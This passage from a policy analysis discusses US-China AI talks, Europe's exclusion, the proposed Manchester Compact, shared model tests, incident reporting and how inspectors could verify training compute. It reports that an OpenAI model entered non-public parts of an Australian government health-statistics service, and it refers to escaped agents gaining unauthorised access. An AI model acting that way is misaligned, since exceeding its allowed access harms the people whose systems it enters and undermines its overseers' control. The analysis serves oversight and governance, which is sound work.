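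In China's account of the Shenzhen talks, published the same day, Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to prevent security risks from AI and always keep it under human control (translated in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*). Both sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese ministry's account records Trump as favouring cooperation too, but does not describe any specific safety mechanism. On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

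American officials gave fuller accounts orally a day later. Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of the guardrails or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on keeping humans in military decisions.

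AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing that understanding in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first wording would rule out a ship's defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself because a sailor would be too slow, while the other two would allow it. Nobody can tell which wording Xi accepted, if any.

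The US and Chinese governments released no agreed text on AI, and the military understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts.

China's silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong. The ministry's account of the May summit, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), did not mention AI either, but a spokesman confirmed the new dialogue five days later. For now, though, the dialogue and the incident channel are the only AI commitments from 2026 that both governments are known to have put in writing, and "joint guardrails" is Trump's phrase. Xi and Trump are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

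### What Europe's absence means

No European government takes part in these talks, and the most obvious consequence is that Europe may not hear about an accident. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, nor would it help if something similar happened at a hospital in Lyon. Europe would depend on the developer reporting the accident to the AI Office, or on the first government to learn of it being willing to pass on the news.

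Other countries could also set the standards without Europe. If the two countries with nearly all the frontier developers agree on which incidents count as serious, or on checks before release, companies will build their procedures around that agreement. The AI Office could still insist on its own requirements, but it would be asking a few dozen firms to do the work twice.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel, both governments would first need domestic systems that require AI companies to report serious incidents. The White House accord of September is voluntary, and China's rules may not cover the developer of an escaped agent. The EU's AI Act already requires American and Chinese companies that sell the most powerful models in Europe to report such incidents. The AI Office might therefore learn of some incidents before the American or Chinese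 government does, and Europe could offer that information in exchange for a seat.

A crisis channel could reasonably leave Europe out at first, because two governments can agree on a telephone line faster than thirty can, and the most dangerous misunderstanding would be between the two with the strongest models. The case for leaving Europe out is weaker for safety standards, which would affect everyone who uses the models.

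### The Manchester Compact and the like-minded countries

Britain wants to bring more countries into an international agreement on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. He plans to seek agreement on it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU and India, so the compact would begin with nearly every government that is important to frontier AI.

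The choice of forum also limits what the compact can contain. The G20 has no staff to inspect anyone, and it works by consensus, so Trump or Xi could insist on weaker wording. This is not quite a veto, since the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 while the United States boycotted the summit. But a compact without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No draft of the compact has been published yet. Independent checks are probably the hardest part to agree on, because they require a company to let in someone it did not choose.

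The EU plans to work more closely on safety with a smaller group of like-minded countries, including Canada and Britain (Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026)). They already have a forum in the international network of AI safety institutes, which governments launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members, which include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United States, have run joint tests of models. China does not belong to the network, though several leading Chinese research institutions have formed an association to act as a counterpart.

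### A small group or a wide one

A small group of governments can do more detailed work. Its members can show each other test results that would help an attacker, because they already share intelligence or have agreements to protect secrets. They can also act together as a market. The EU, Britain and Canada together have about 560 million people, and a developer would find a common test before release harder to avoid than three separate ones.

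But the United States is the only member of such a group that is home to several frontier developers, and it currently rejects binding rules. Without China, the group's standards would also not cover Chinese open-weight models, which are the most likely to spread beyond anyone's control. Beijing could fairly call the group the kind of exclusive club it has been complaining about.

A broad group that included China would cover Chinese models, and its members would be less afraid that others were using a slowdown to overtake them. But the summit texts with the most signatures impose the fewest duties, which suggests that such a group would agree to little.

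The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals is a partly encouraging precedent for starting small. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987. China joined in 1991, after the members had set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave China another reason to join.

An AI agreement could offer China access to chips, or protect its developers from sanctions if they passed the tests. Current American policy is roughly the opposite, as is Amodei's proposal to keep chips from China first and negotiate later. The comparison is also weak because chemical companies had substitutes to sell, but nobody has a harmless substitute for a frontier model.

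Dividing the subject up may be more practical than choosing one group to handle all of it. *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper based on 714 documents from international organisations, recommends cooperating in specific fields without waiting for agreement on broad principles. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, correctly predicted that the world would end up with several overlapping institutions and no single one in charge. This overlap lets China and Europe cooperate on accidents while they disagree about censorship. The danger is that a government can join the institutions that require little and avoid the stricter ones.

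### Common tests

European and Chinese courts, regulators and companies work so differently that an agreement could not depend on either side adopting the other's law. It would have to specify a few results that both sides could deliver, such as a shared way of measuring whether a model is dangerous.

The compulsory tests are currently incompatible because Europe's cover large-scale dangers, while China's cover what a chatbot tells the public. Voluntary testing in China is much closer to European practice, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state think tank CAICT already test for many of the same dangers. The two sides could agree on a test of hacking ability and leave each other's content rules alone.

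They would still have to protect the questions, because developers could train on leaked ones, and a detailed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might be useful to a terrorist. Each side could instead keep its own questions secret and compare the two sets by running them on an open-weight model. Suppose a European and a Chinese laboratory both download Kimi K3 and test it separately. If one finds it far more dangerous than the other does, their methods differ and they need to find out why. If they agree on K3 and on several other open models, each has some reason to trust the other's result for a model it cannot access. This would cost little and reveal no company's secrets. It could support an agreement but not verify it, because it would not show whether a laboratory had reported honestly on its own country's closed models.

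### Incident reports

European and Chinese incident reporting is partly compatible. Both require reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, but Europe requires them from the model's developer and China from the operator of the affected network. China also treats illegal content as a reportable incident, and this can include political jokes, which European regulators would not want reported to them.

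A narrow common definition would avoid most of this. Triolo suggests an alert whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution instead expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the summer's break-ins had crossed between the two countries, they would have triggered an alert under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's. Triolo's test would produce more alerts, some of them trivial, but it would also give warning before anybody was hurt. That seems preferable while incidents are still rare enough to investigate one by one.

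Secrecy is a further obstacle. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that protects it adequately. No such arrangement with China is known to exist. A report of how an agent escaped may also explain how to repeat the attack. The first alerts would therefore have to be limited to what happened, when, which systems are at risk and whom to call.

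### Verifying how much computing a developer uses

An agreement to slow down would be most likely to fail at verification, because each side has to know that the other is not secretly training a stronger model. Computing power is the easiest part of training to check because it requires many chips and a lot of electricity.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations. Blue Heron, the invented developer in Hangzhou, declares 10,000 chips, which together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. The shortest time in which it could break the limit is:

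10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

An inspector who counted the chips and came back every six months would have a good chance of catching a forbidden run in progress. With 100,000 chips, Blue Heron would need only 29 days per run and could finish several between visits. Satellites could probably find a site of that size, which might draw well over 100 megawatts, but they could not show what the chips were doing, and the company might say the chips were answering customers' questions.

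To settle that, inspectors would need records from the training itself. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for this in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and records the data used in between. An inspector picks some of these stretches at random and reruns them to see whether the declared data really lead from one copy to the next. If Blue Heron had falsified 50 of 1,000 stretches and the inspector reran 60, the chance of catching at least one false record would be:

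1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The reruns would take 6% of the computing used in the original training, which is a lot but not unreasonable. The method shows only that the declared run was reported accurately. It cannot reveal an undeclared second cluster, so inspectors would also need a reliable count of chips in the whole country. They would also need some way to keep Blue Heron's weights and data secret while they worked.

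European and Chinese inspection practices are incompatible, although the AI Act and China's draft export rules both use training operations as their unit. The Commission is preparing to let its own inspectors examine weights and hardware for models on the EU market. China has no comparable arrangement for foreign inspectors, and European governments have not offered to let Chinese officials into Mistral's data centres.

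American chip controls give Chinese developers a reason not to declare their chips under an international agreement. A developer that declared all of its chips might reveal that it had smuggled some of them, or had rented others abroad without the licence that the United States now requires. The United States could then use the declaration to decide what to cut off next. An agreement would probably have to prohibit using the declared figures to impose sanctions, and the United States would have to honour that commitment while Congress debated stricter controls.
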